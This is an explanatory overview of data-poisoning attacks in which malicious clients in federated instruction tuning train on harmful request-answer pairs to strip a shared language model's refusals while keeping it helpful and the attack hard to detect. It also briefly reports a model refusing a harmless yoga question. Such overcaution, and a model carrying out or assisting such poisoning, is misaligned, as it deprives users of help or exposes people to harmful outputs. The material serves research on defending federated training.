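# Data poisoning attacks on the safety alignment of language models trained by federated instruction tuning

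## What is federated instruction tuning, and where does its safety come from?

In federated instruction tuning, several parties train one language model together without sharing their training data. Instruction tuning teaches a model to answer requests by training it on example requests and good answers. In federated learning, many data holders, called clients, train a shared model on their own data and send a coordinating server only the resulting changes to the model. Combining the two creates a weakness, because whether the shared model refuses harmful requests can depend on training data that only the client holding it can inspect.

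### Instruction tuning and safety alignment

A language model begins as a pretrained model, a network that has learned from a large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A pretrained model continues text, so it may well follow a user's question with more questions. Instruction tuning trains it further on pairs of an instruction and a response until it reliably responds. What the model learns depends on the pairs, so the same procedure can also provide safety alignment, which is training that leads a model to refuse harmful requests and stay helpful on others.

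*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2025) sorts these pairs into three types. Normal data pairs an ordinary request with a helpful answer, such as a question about how long to boil an egg with a response that gives seven minutes for a soft yolk and ten for a firm one. Aligned data pairs a harmful request with a safe answer. For example, a user asks how to get into a colleague's email account without her knowledge, and the response declines and suggests asking her for the message the user needs. Unaligned data pairs a harmful request with a harmful answer, and a model trained on it learns to comply with such requests. In a safe federation, every client holds only normal and aligned data.

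### One federated round

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated learning, which was developed at Google with phones in mind. The photos and messages on a phone make good training data, but they are private and often bulky, so the researchers left the data on the phones and sent the model to them. Language models are often trained this way because good instruction data takes much human effort to collect and few parties have enough of it. *OpenFedLLM* (2024), which introduced the software that Ye and colleagues built on, reports better results from federated training than from each client training alone. On financial tasks, a federated Llama2-7B beat GPT-4, a far larger general model.

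The goal is a set of parameters $\theta$ that makes the average loss over everybody's data as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n} L_k(\theta), \qquad L_k(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\sum_{j} \log P(s_{i,j} \mid s_{i,<j};\, \theta)$$

Here $K$ is the number of clients, $n_k$ is the number of training examples client $k$ holds, and $n$ is the total over all clients. $L_k$ is the loss on client $k$'s data, $s_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th token of that client's $i$-th example, and $s_{i,<j}$ is the tokens before it. $P$ is the probability the model assigns to the actual next token. The loss falls as the model assigns higher probability to the client's examples, whatever they contain.

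Nobody can compute this sum in one place, since nobody has all the data. Training therefore proceeds in rounds. In round $t$:

1. The server draws a set $S_t$ of clients and sends them the current parameters $\theta_t$ of the global model, the one that all the clients share.
2. Each of these clients starts from $\theta_t$ and trains for a few steps on its own data, just as it would if it were tuning a model alone.
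3. Each client subtracts $\theta_t$ from the parameters it ended up with and returns the difference $\Delta_k$, its update.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the result to $\theta_t$.

The standard rule for the last step is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues proposed. Li, Ngai and colleagues (2024), in *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, write it for a round in which only some clients take part:

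$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}\, \Delta_k$$

The fraction is client $k$'s share of all the examples held by the clients in that round. If three clients hold 500, 500 and 1,000 examples, the first two updates count for a quarter each and the third for a half. In the main experiments of Ye and colleagues, there are ten clients with 500 examples each, and the server selects three per round, so each update counts for a third. Each selected client trains for ten steps of 16 examples. Over the 100 rounds, a client is selected about 30 times on average, so it goes through its own data nearly ten times.

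It matters that all clients start a round from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues averaged pairs of small digit-recognition networks trained on separate data. The average performed poorly when the two networks had started from different random values, but when they had started from the same values, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. The researchers also assumed that clients' data would be non-IID, meaning that its distribution differs from client to client. For example, one client may hold medical questions and another arithmetic, and averaging has to work despite such differences.

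### LoRA, or how an update stays small

Llama2-7B has nearly seven billion parameters, and sending a change for each of them every round would be slow and costly. Most federated experiments on language models avoid this with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed for ordinary fine-tuning. Take one weight matrix $W_0$ of the model, with $d$ rows and $m$ columns. LoRA leaves $W_0$ as it is and adds a product of two thin matrices:

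$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

$B$ is a $d \times r$ matrix and $A$ is an $r \times m$ matrix, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $m$. The constant $\alpha$ sets the scale. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. $B$ starts at zero, so the product $BA$ is also zero and the model at first behaves exactly as it did before.

Each attention matrix in Llama-2-7B is 4,096 by 4,096, or 16,777,216 entries. At rank 32, which Ye and colleagues used, $A$ and $B$ together have $32 \times (4096 + 4096) = 262{,}144$ entries, one sixty-fourth as many. Across the whole of Llama-2-7B-Chat, Li, Ngai and colleagues trained 40.0 million of 6.8 billion parameters, or 0.59%. Everyone in the federation holds the same frozen base model, and the $\theta$ sent back and forth consists only of the $A$ and $B$ matrices. Training so few parameters also let Ye and colleagues run their experiments on a single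 consumer graphics card. A small update can still be effective. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough to adapt matrices in GPT-3 whose full rank was 12,288.

### What the server can see

The server receives only a list of numbers, and the text stays with the clients, so the server cannot check it for harmful answers. A malicious client can exploit that.

McMahan and colleagues pointed out that an update can still leak private information. If a simple model takes word counts as its input, the non-zero entries of its gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. Recovering text from the summed gradients of a large dense network is harder, though McMahan and colleagues wrote that attacks remain possible. A server that reconstructed its clients' text to check it would defeat the purpose of federated training, and the safety experiments assume that the server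 does not do this.

An attacker inside the federation can poison either the data or the model. In data poisoning, it changes only its training data, then runs the prescribed training and sends back the resulting update. In model poisoning, it also manipulates the update, for instance by enlarging it so that it outweighs the others in the average. The safety attack, in which malicious clients train on unaligned data so that the global model answers harmful requests, is data poisoning. Li, Ngai and colleagues state that their attackers choose the examples but must follow the training protocol and cannot change the frozen weights. Such an attacker needs a dataset but no particular skill in optimisation, and its update comes from ordinary training.

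### How experiments measure safety and helpfulness

Researchers test a tuned model by giving it a fixed set of harmful requests and classifying its answers. The set is nearly always AdvBench, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which describes it as 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) counts 520, 24 of which ask for instructions for the same thing. With 520 requests, one answer changes a percentage by 0.19 points, so a difference of one or two points between methods amounts to about five to ten answers.

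The safety rate is the share of these requests that get a safe response, and it depends heavily on who or what judges the responses. The cheapest method is string matching, in which a program searches the answer for stock phrases of refusal, such as "I'm sorry", and counts the answer as safe if it finds one. A model may apologise and then comply, and the program will record a refusal. Words on the list also turn up in harmful text. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found "illegal", which is on one such list, in 15.33% of harmful responses. The program can also count harmless answers as unsafe, because an answer that warns the user, changes the subject, or is incoherent or empty may contain no listed phrase.

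Souly and colleagues compared automatic judges with human raters and found that string matching rated answers as more harmful than the humans did, by an average of 0.484 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their answers came mostly from jailbreaks (requests reworded to get past a model's refusals), which often produce rambling and useless text, so the bias may be smaller for models fine-tuned to comply. In a test by Yang and colleagues, three string matchers scored between 0.000 and 0.005 out of 1. A yes-or-no judge earns credit on a request in this test only if it flags all four harmful answers and none of the three safe ones, so it can score near zero while being right about most single answers.

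MD-Judge is a language model that reads a request and its answer together and labels the pair safe or unsafe. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) made it in *SALAD-Bench* by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on labelled pairs. On their own test questions, it reached an F1 score of 0.818, compared with 0.058 for keyword matching (F1 combines the share of unsafe answers that a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect). Its accuracy was 83.72% on HarmBench, a set from outside its training data. Some of its training pairs came from BeaverTails, a public collection that humans have labelled for safety, so it may recognise harmful answers in that style more readily than others. Ye and colleagues drew their attackers' data from the same collection in half of their main experiments.

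MD-Judge may also share the faults that Yang and colleagues found in comparable classifiers, though they did not test MD-Judge itself. Those classifiers tended to overrate empty agreement, where a model promises help and then gives none. Several also classified harmful content as harmless when the answer presented it as an example of what not to do.

The attack success rate is the share of requests that produce what the attacker wants, here a harmful answer. Li, Dong and colleagues define it as one minus the safety rate, which holds only if the same judge is used for both. In their federated experiments, Li, Ngai and colleagues used a model accessed through OpenAI's API as the judge, and they call its verdicts approximate. An attack success rate of 80% in their work is therefore not equivalent to a safety rate of 20% measured by string matching elsewhere. A yes-or-no count also ignores how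 useful a harmful answer would be. The grader that Souly and colleagues propose gives refusals zero and scores other answers on how specific and convincing they are, but the federated studies discussed so far did not use it.

Ye and colleagues also report two other metrics. One is the average score from a reward model, a network trained to predict how humans would rate an answer. Higher is better, but the scale has no natural zero, and a low score can mean that an answer is unsafe or merely bad. The other is the first-turn score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness marked out of ten. It doesn't measure safety or, because only the first turn is used, performance in longer conversations.

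### Two starting points

These measures let us identify the source of a federated model's safety, which differs between the two main sets of experiments.

Ye and colleagues start from the pretrained Llama2-7B. It has had no safety training, so whatever it knows about refusing it must learn from the clients during the federated rounds. Their honest clients hold samples from LMSYS-Chat and WildChat, two large collections of real conversations with chatbots, in which the chatbots presumably turned down some harmful requests. In a further experiment half of each client's examples are programming tasks from a dataset called CodeAlpaca. Without any attacker, the resulting models scored as follows:

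| Clients' data | Safety rate, string matching | Safety rate, MD-Judge | Reward-model score | MT-Bench, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | 82.88% | 66.15% | −1.72 | 4.19 |
| WildChat | 79.04% | 43.27% | −1.63 | 4.75 |
| Half LMSYS-Chat, half CodeAlpaca | 60.00% | 42.12% | −2.15 | 4.08 |

None of these models is especially safe. Even with every client honest, MD-Judge rates the WildChat model's answers to more than half of the harmful requests as unsafe. The mixture with code is less safe than LMSYS-Chat alone, as expected if the model learns refusals from the conversations, since the mixture has only half as many. The two judges also differ widely. Their safety rates for the WildChat model are almost 36 points apart, so at least that share of its answers contained a refusal phrase but were still rated unsafe by MD-Judge. We can't tell from the rates alone which judge was right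 about those answers. The reward model scores the WildChat model slightly higher than the LMSYS-Chat one, although its safety rate is lower under both judges.

Li, Ngai and colleagues start from chat models such as Llama-2-7B-Chat and Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct, which their developers had aligned before release. Before federated tuning, these models gave harmful answers to fewer than 4% of the test requests. The honest clients then train on medical exam questions or mathematics problems, which don't teach the model to refuse harmful requests. In this setup, the safety comes from the developers' earlier alignment, which federated tuning can preserve or erode.

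The claim that an attack lowered safety therefore means different things depending on the starting model. For a chat model, it means that training removed safety alignment the developers had put in, and the natural comparison is with the model before the first round. A pretrained model has no such alignment to remove, so the only fair comparison is with a second federated run without attackers. That run may also produce a model that answers many harmful requests, as with WildChat.

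## How does one client's data make the shared model unsafe?

A malicious client makes the global model unsafe by training on unaligned data and sending the resulting update to the server, which averages it with the other clients' updates. Ye and colleagues first described this safety attack in June 2024. In one experiment, one malicious client among ten lowered the safety rate, measured by string matching, from 79.04% to 54.81%.

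### What the attacker wants, controls and knows

Ye and colleagues assume that each attacker is one client in the federation and wants a global model that answers harmful requests but behaves normally on all others. Normal behaviour helps hide the attack, because people who use the model for ordinary work would notice if it got worse. The attacker also receives the improved global model, like any other client, so it benefits if the model is capable.

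In this threat model, the attacker controls only its own training data. It can't access other clients' data or influence when the server selects it. It only needs to know where to find unaligned data or how to get an existing language model to write some.

Both are easy, partly because safety research requires examples of bad answers. An attacker can keep only the pairs in BeaverTails that annotators marked as unsafe. HH-RLHF, another public dataset, contains two answers to each request and records which one people preferred. The attacker can take the rejected answers, although some of these are presumably just the worse of two harmless replies.

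Public collections are finite, so Ye and colleagues also generated unaligned data without writing or labeling anything by hand. An off-the-shelf model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, wrote harmful requests and then answered them. Data from two other freely available models also lowered safety sharply. In these experiments, an attacker needs only 500 examples to match the size of an honest client's dataset.

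### From one client's loss to everyone's model

The malicious client minimises the same loss as the other clients. If the model assigns probability $p$ to the next token in the training text, the loss on that token is $-\log p$, and the gradient with respect to the token's score is $p - 1$. Training therefore has the strongest effect on tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

Suppose, for illustration, that the model tends to refuse and gives the first word of a harmful answer a probability of 0.001. The loss on that word is 6.9 and the gradient is −0.999, close to its maximum size. A later word that follows naturally from the preceding text may have a probability of 0.6, which gives a loss of 0.5 and a gradient of −0.4. So the first few words, where the model either refuses or starts to answer, account for a large part of the client's update.

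The server then averages this update with the others. Let $R(\theta)$ be the log-odds that a model with parameters $\theta$ refuses some harmful request. When three clients with equally large datasets take part and their updates are small, the change in one round is approximately

$$R(\theta_{t+1}) - R(\theta_t) \approx \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\nabla R \cdot \Delta_1 + \nabla R \cdot \Delta_2 + \nabla R \cdot \Delta_3\right)$$

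Each term is the amount by which one client's update alone would make refusal more or less likely. If client 3 is malicious, its term is negative, and averaging divides it by three. Only positive terms from the honest clients can cancel what remains. An honest client that trained on recipes and homework questions can contribute little to this, because its data contains no examples of refusal.

In the next round, every client starts from $\theta_{t+1}$, so the honest clients train a model that is already somewhat more likely to answer harmful requests. They cannot reverse this change unless their data contains refusals, and the attacker's small contributions accumulate over successive rounds.

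### How often the server selects an attacker

In the main experiments of Ye and colleagues, three of the ten clients are malicious and the server draws three clients at random per round. There are 120 ways to choose three clients from ten, which gives the following chances by simple arithmetic:

| Attackers in the round | Possible draws | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 29.2% |
| One | 63 | 52.5% |
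| Two | 21 | 17.5% |
| Three | 1 | 0.8% |

At least one attacker takes part in 85 of the 120 possible draws, or 70.8%. Attackers form a majority in 22 of them, or 18.3%. Over 100 rounds, we should expect about 71 to include at least one attacker and about 18 to have more attackers than honest clients, even though attackers make up less than a third of the federation.

The server receives 300 updates in total, of which 90 come from attackers on average. The standard deviation is 7, so in most runs the attackers supply between 25% and 35% of all updates. Chance has a larger effect on when those updates arrive. Ye and colleagues lower the learning rate over the rounds, so updates near the end change the model less than early ones. A series of rounds without attackers would therefore repair less at the end of training than at the beginning.

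A lone attacker among ten clients takes part in 30% of rounds and supplies a tenth of all updates. In each of those rounds, two honest clients outnumber it and dilute its update.

With three attackers, 30% of updates come from malicious clients and 70% from honest ones. To keep $R$ unchanged, the average honest update must raise it by three sevenths of the amount by which the average malicious update lowers it. Whether it can do so depends on how many refusals the honest clients have in their data.

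### Harmful answers against refusals

The three attackers hold 1,500 harmful answers in total. The seven honest clients hold 3,500 examples, most of which concern ordinary requests. Ye and colleagues do not report how many of the 3,500 are refusals. If 2% were, a figure chosen only for illustration, harmful answers would outnumber the 70 refusals by about 21 to one. At 10%, the ratio would still be more than four to one. Refusals would have to make up about 43% of the honest clients' examples to match the harmful answers in number.

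The true share is hard to establish. *Cannot or Should Not* (2024), an analysis of refusals in instruction data, notes that little is known about what these datasets contain because most are proprietary. LMSYS-Chat and WildChat are public, and Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, labelled refusals in both to measure whether users leave after a model refuses a request. Refusal rates in these two datasets depend heavily on the model and the request. For instance, Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of requests that a moderation tool had scored as even slightly risky. The labels also include refusals for lack of ability, such as when a model says it can't open a file, which do little for safety.

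Kireyev's method relies on a model sometimes refusing one request but answering a nearly identical one. The logs of the most heavily used models contain hundreds of such pairs. An honest client that samples its data from these logs may therefore hold some answers that a safety trainer would have removed, so its updates train the shared model less strongly to refuse.

If a model sees the same kind of harmful request many times and a fraction $q$ of the training answers are refusals, the loss per request is smallest when the model refuses with probability $q$. With the illustrative count of 70 refusals and 1,500 harmful answers, $q$ is 4.5%. The attacked models were mostly safer than that, with MD-Judge safety rates from about 6% to 26%. Some difference is expected because an answer can be safe without being a refusal and the test requests differ from the attackers' examples. The 2% may also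 be wrong. Still, the calculation explains why some refusals remain after the attack. As harmful answers become more likely, their gradients shrink and those of the training refusals grow, until the two balance.

### Refusal depends on the first few words

Such brief training may have so large an effect because safety alignment mainly changes how a model begins its answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* and call it shallow safety alignment. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

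They tested how much this opening matters on the pretrained Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but only 2.1% when they made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The model had already learned in pretraining that people who begin this way don't go on to help with the request. Developers can therefore make a model look safe by changing the probabilities of a few opening tokens.

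To test whether real alignment takes this shortcut, the researchers compared the token-by-token predictions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and its pretrained version on harmful answers. The predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less afterwards, so once an answer has begun harmfully, the chat model tends to continue it much as the pretrained model would. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the alignment of current models as shallow in this sense.

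Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned the chat model on 100 harmful pairs, with 64 examples per step. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Loss and gradients were largest at the first few tokens, where the model's predictions also changed most. In Ye and colleagues' federation, a client takes ten steps per round, but it uses smaller batches and LoRA, and its update is averaged with those of other clients at the end of the round, so the speeds are not directly comparable.

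A further experiment suggests that the change in the opening tokens causes most of the loss of safety. Qi and colleagues modified the training loss to keep the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to those of the original chat model. Training on the same harmful pairs then produced an attack success rate of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under the normal training loss. A server could in principle prescribe the modified loss, and an attacker who follows the protocol would have to use it. But it requires an aligned reference model, which a federation that starts from a pretrained model does not have.

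Depth of alignment is only part of the explanation. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to a refusal after starting a harmful answer. Attacks that supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer then succeeded in only 2.8% of cases. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the model's safety, although less completely in several tests.

These results come from chat models trained by a single party. Ye and colleagues' main experiments start from a pretrained model, so the attackers only need to stop it from learning to refuse. If refusal depends mostly on a response's opening words, the honest clients' refusals and the attackers' answers have opposing effects on the same few tokens. This is an inference, because Ye and colleagues did not measure changes token by token.

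### Refusal inside the model

Other researchers have looked for refusal in a model's internal activations, the vectors of numbers that it computes for each token as it reads a request. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these vectors over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted:

$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

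They calculated this difference at several layers and token positions and kept the one that controlled refusal best. In 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, removing the component along $r$ from all activations largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding $r$ made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous.

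A rank-one change to each weight matrix that writes to these activations can make the same removal permanent. A rank-32 LoRA update can represent such a change in any matrix it covers. This helps explain how a small update can undo refusal, but it doesn't prove that poisoned training finds this particular solution. In one test, the edited Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of harmful requests without its default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request), but with only 22.6% when the prompt was included.

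Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds different directions for different kinds of refusal, with the safety-related ones close together, and some components of refusal remain after one direction is removed. *Minionese* (2026) reviews work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control refusal. The exact number matters little for a safety attack, because gradient descent adjusts the model in whatever way lowers the loss, so the attacker never has to find the directions.

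Two studies tracked these directions during fine-tuning. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only ten harmful examples. As training went on, harmful requests activated the refusal directions less, the directions shifted, and the attack success rate rose, but this is only a correlation. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, found that the refusal direction drifts during instruction tuning, most sharply at the start. Penalizing movement along it reduced both the drift and the loss of safety, which is better evidence that the drift is a cause.

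Du and colleagues observed this drift while training on ordinary reasoning problems and conversations, without any harmful examples. When a federation starts from a chat model, the honest majority may therefore fail to counteract the attackers and may even weaken refusal further. The size of the effect depends on the data. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on dialogue summaries, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 23.4%, but on mathematics problems it reached only 3.3%. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports rates above 52% after training all of a model's parameters on 100 harmless examples, even when the researchers chose examples that conflicted least with safety.

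A model that has stopped refusing may still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. *Minionese* reports that Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and that the harmfulness direction could remain active when a jailbreak suppressed the refusal direction. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) applies the same distinction to harmful fine-tuning. If the distinction holds there, a safety attack mainly breaks the connection between recognising harm and refusing, which is a smaller change than erasing the model's knowledge of what is harmful.

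### Why ordinary answers stay the same

The attackers' data contains no ordinary requests, so it includes no wrong answers to them, and the honest clients keep training the model on normal data in most rounds. The harmful answers are also fluent, detailed and relevant to the request, so learning to write them has much in common with learning to be helpful. Ye and colleagues say this similarity is why the attack is hard to see in the updates, unlike an attack that trains an image classifier on wrong labels.

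Their helpfulness scores support this, with some variation. When the honest clients used LMSYS-Chat, the first-turn MT-Bench score was 4.19 without an attack, 4.14 when the attackers used BeaverTails and 4.19 when they used generated data. When the honest clients used WildChat, the attack reduced helpfulness slightly, from 4.75 to 4.54 with BeaverTails and 4.40 with generated data.

Arditi and colleagues found a similar separation when they directly removed the refusal direction. In the largest model of each of the five families they tested, scores on general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. But all five models lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Its questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, and answering them truthfully often involves declining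 to go along with the question.

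## How does this differ from poisoning a classifier?

An attacker who poisons a federated classifier usually trains it to give wrong labels to inputs that honest clients label correctly. In an attack on safety alignment, malicious clients train the model to give fluent answers to harmful requests, which may rarely appear in the honest clients' data. The malicious updates therefore conflict less with the honest ones, though how much less depends on how many refusals the honest clients' data contains.

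### Label flipping

*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) studied label flipping. The attacker relabels all its examples of a source class as a target class, for example by labeling its photos of dogs as cats. It leaves the photos unchanged and trains as the server prescribes, so the attack is data poisoning and requires no knowledge of the model.

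Their main experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small photos in ten classes. They divided the training photos at random among 50 clients, five of which took part in each round. The attack succeeds if it lowers the recall of the source class, here the share of test photos of dogs that the model labels as dogs. With 40% of clients malicious, recall fell to 0%, but accuracy over all ten classes fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. With 10% malicious, the source class lost about six points of recall in each of three such attacks, and the eight uninvolved classes together changed by at most 0.34 points.

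### Federated backdoors

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier to label green cars as birds but classify other cars correctly. They also trained a word predictor to complete a chosen sentence with a chosen word.

The attacker in "How To Backdoor Federated Learning" changes both its training data and the update it sends, and changing the update makes this model poisoning. It mixes 20 trigger images into each batch of 64 so that its model learns the backdoor without forgetting the ordinary task. In the image experiments, the server added one hundredth of each update to the global model, so the attacker multiplied its own update by 100 before sending it. Once the global model has nearly converged, the honest updates roughly cancel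 out, and the new global model is close to the attacker's own.

An attack succeeds if the model has high accuracy on the ordinary task and high backdoor accuracy, meaning that it usually gives the attacker's answer to inputs with the trigger. A single attacker in a single round raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100%, after which it gradually declined. The image test was narrow, since it used 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three photos. Data poisoning alone failed in a single round, and over repeated rounds it needed 20% of the clients to match what the enlarged updates achieved with 1%.

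Attackers who target safety alignment don't enlarge their updates, but Ye and colleagues tested attacks in which 10% to 40% of clients were malicious, and data poisoning can also damage classifiers at those proportions. The results therefore don't show that language models are easier to poison than classifiers.

*Beyond Corner Patches* (2026), a paper on image backdoors, uses an image-editing model to add realistic triggers, such as sunglasses on a person's face, to the attacker's training photos.

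### Why flipped labels conflict with honest ones

Suppose a classifier has only two classes, cat and dog. It computes a score for each and turns the scores $z$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad L = -\log p_{\text{label}}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for the class on the label and 0 for the other. If the model is undecided about a photo, both probabilities are 0.5, and the gradient depends only on the label:

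| Label | Gradient for the (cat, dog) scores | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (−0.5, 0.5) | Cat score rises, dog score falls |
| Dog | (0.5, −0.5) | Cat score falls, dog score rises |

The two gradients are exact opposites, so they cancel if one client labels the photo correctly and another flips the label. With two honest clients and one attacker, the average is (−0.17, 0.17), so the model still learns the correct label, but the update is a third as large as it would be without the attacker.

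Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, derived this gradient and looked for the conflict in a network with about 11 million parameters. They trained one client once on correct labels and once with its cats relabelled as dogs. In the parameters attached to the cat and dog outputs, the two gradients were 115 degrees apart, so they partly opposed each other. But the two whole updates were only 0.41 degrees apart and had almost the same length. Most labels were the same in both runs, and the early layers of such a network extract features useful for every class.

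The server can detect label flipping easily only if it knows which part of a client's update to inspect. This is fairly simple for a classifier, because each class has its own output. A language model's outputs are tokens, and no token stands for complying with harmful requests, since the words that begin a harmful answer also begin ordinary ones. If clients apply LoRA only to the attention matrices, their updates don't include the output layer.

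### Do honest and malicious clients share a goal?

Ye and colleagues say the attack is hard to detect because harmful answers resemble helpful ones. An honest client may train the model to explain how to make a sandwich, while a malicious client trains it to explain something dangerous. Both teach the model to answer in detail without refusing, so their updates should share a direction.

The same gradient lets us check this. Suppose a language model is undecided between starting to answer and refusing. Training on either client's example gives the gradient (−0.5, 0.5) for the scores of (answer, refuse), so at this level they agree completely. The weights also depend on the request. In the last layer, the gradient for the weights is the product $\delta a^\top$, where $\delta$ is the gradient for the scores and $a$ is the vector of activations that the model computes from the request. For two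 examples, the cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular and −1 for opposite) is then

$$\cos(\delta_1 a_1^\top,\ \delta_2 a_2^\top) = \cos(\delta_1, \delta_2)\cdot\cos(a_1, a_2)$$

The next table applies this to three pairs of examples. The similarities between activations are invented for illustration, except for the pair with the same photo, whose similarity must be 1.

| Honest example | Malicious example | Scores | Activations | Weights |
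|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo with correct label | Same photo, flipped label | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Ordinary request, answered | Harmful request, answered | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Harmful request, refused | Similar harmful request, answered | −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 |

The second row partly supports Ye and colleagues. The two gradients point in the same direction to the extent that the model represents both requests alike, and Arditi and colleagues found that chat models represent harmful and harmless requests differently. The attacker's gradient therefore has one component in common with the gradient from ordinary answers and another specific to harmful requests.

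The common component should also shrink during training. Once the model has a 0.99 probability of answering an ordinary request rather than refusing it, the honest gradient for that choice is only (−0.01, 0.01). A chat model answers nearly all ordinary requests from the start, so honest clients can teach it little more about answering instead of refusing. The argument is therefore most plausible in the early rounds of a federation that starts from a pretrained model, although tokens later in a response may still train both kinds of client towards detailed answers.

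In the third row, the honest client's data again conflicts with the attacker's. Ye and colleagues illustrate their argument with an honest client that has an ordinary request, but their definition of honest data also includes refusals of harmful requests. An honest client that holds refusals opposes the attacker much as a client with correct labels opposes label flipping.

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this conflict in chat models fine-tuned by a single party. It compared the gradient from safety examples, mostly refusals, with the gradient from a user's training data. The cosine similarity was 0.02 when the user's data was harmless, −0.05 when a quarter of it was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. The last value is an angle of about 99 degrees, so there is a conflict, but it is small. Two large gradients can be almost perpendicular overall and still conflict strongly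 on refusal, as the flipped labels did on cats and dogs.

Conflicting gradients may also explain why harmless data can weaken refusal. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that gradients from ordinary tasks often point partly against those from safety data. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 20 epochs (passes through the data), its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 14.5% with mathematics data, 45.0% with database code and 100% with 100 harmful pairs. Yi and colleagues used sentiment classification as their default harmless task, which may explain why they found no conflict there.

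An honest client whose training data is code can push the model in the same direction as an attacker, though less strongly, so the two are harder to tell apart.

*What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) provides more direct evidence that harmless and harmful training data overlap. The researchers searched harmless data for examples whose gradients or internal representations resembled those of harmful ones. Fine-tuning on 100 of these examples damaged safety about as much as fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, and far more than fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples chosen at random. Some ordinary examples therefore have a great deal in common with an attacker's data, though the typical one has much less.

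Updates from honest and malicious clients can share a component and still differ. Ye and colleagues saw no separate groups when they compared whole updates, but *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) reports that LoRA updates from the two kinds of client have distinguishable properties.

### The three attacks compared

| | Label flipping | Backdoor | Safety attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples | Real inputs with wrong labels | Inputs with a trigger and the attacker's chosen output | Harmful requests with fluent, relevant answers |
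| Trigger | None | Required | None |
| Ordinary accuracy tests | Small overall loss, large loss in one class | Little or no change | Little change in helpfulness |
| Variety among honest clients | Different mixtures of the same classes | Different classes, writing styles and vocabularies | Different tasks and topics, with or without refusals |
| Harm | Wrong predictions for one class | Wrong predictions when the trigger is present | Help with harmful requests |

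The attack stays hidden mainly because the server can't read the data. The poisoned answers are fluent, so a program that looks for mislabelled or garbled examples would find nothing wrong with them, but a person or a safety classifier reading them would often recognise the problem at once. Backdoor examples vary more in how natural they look. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists triggers that range from a meaningless token such as "cf" in front of a film review to a change in grammar or writing style.

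A server might detect label flipping with ordinary tests if it examines each class separately. The equivalent tests for a safety attack measure helpfulness, and those scores barely change. When the honest clients' data was half conversation and half code, Ye and colleagues found that the attacked model solved 24 of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval (14.63%), compared with 28 (17.07%) without the attack. This difference may be due to chance.

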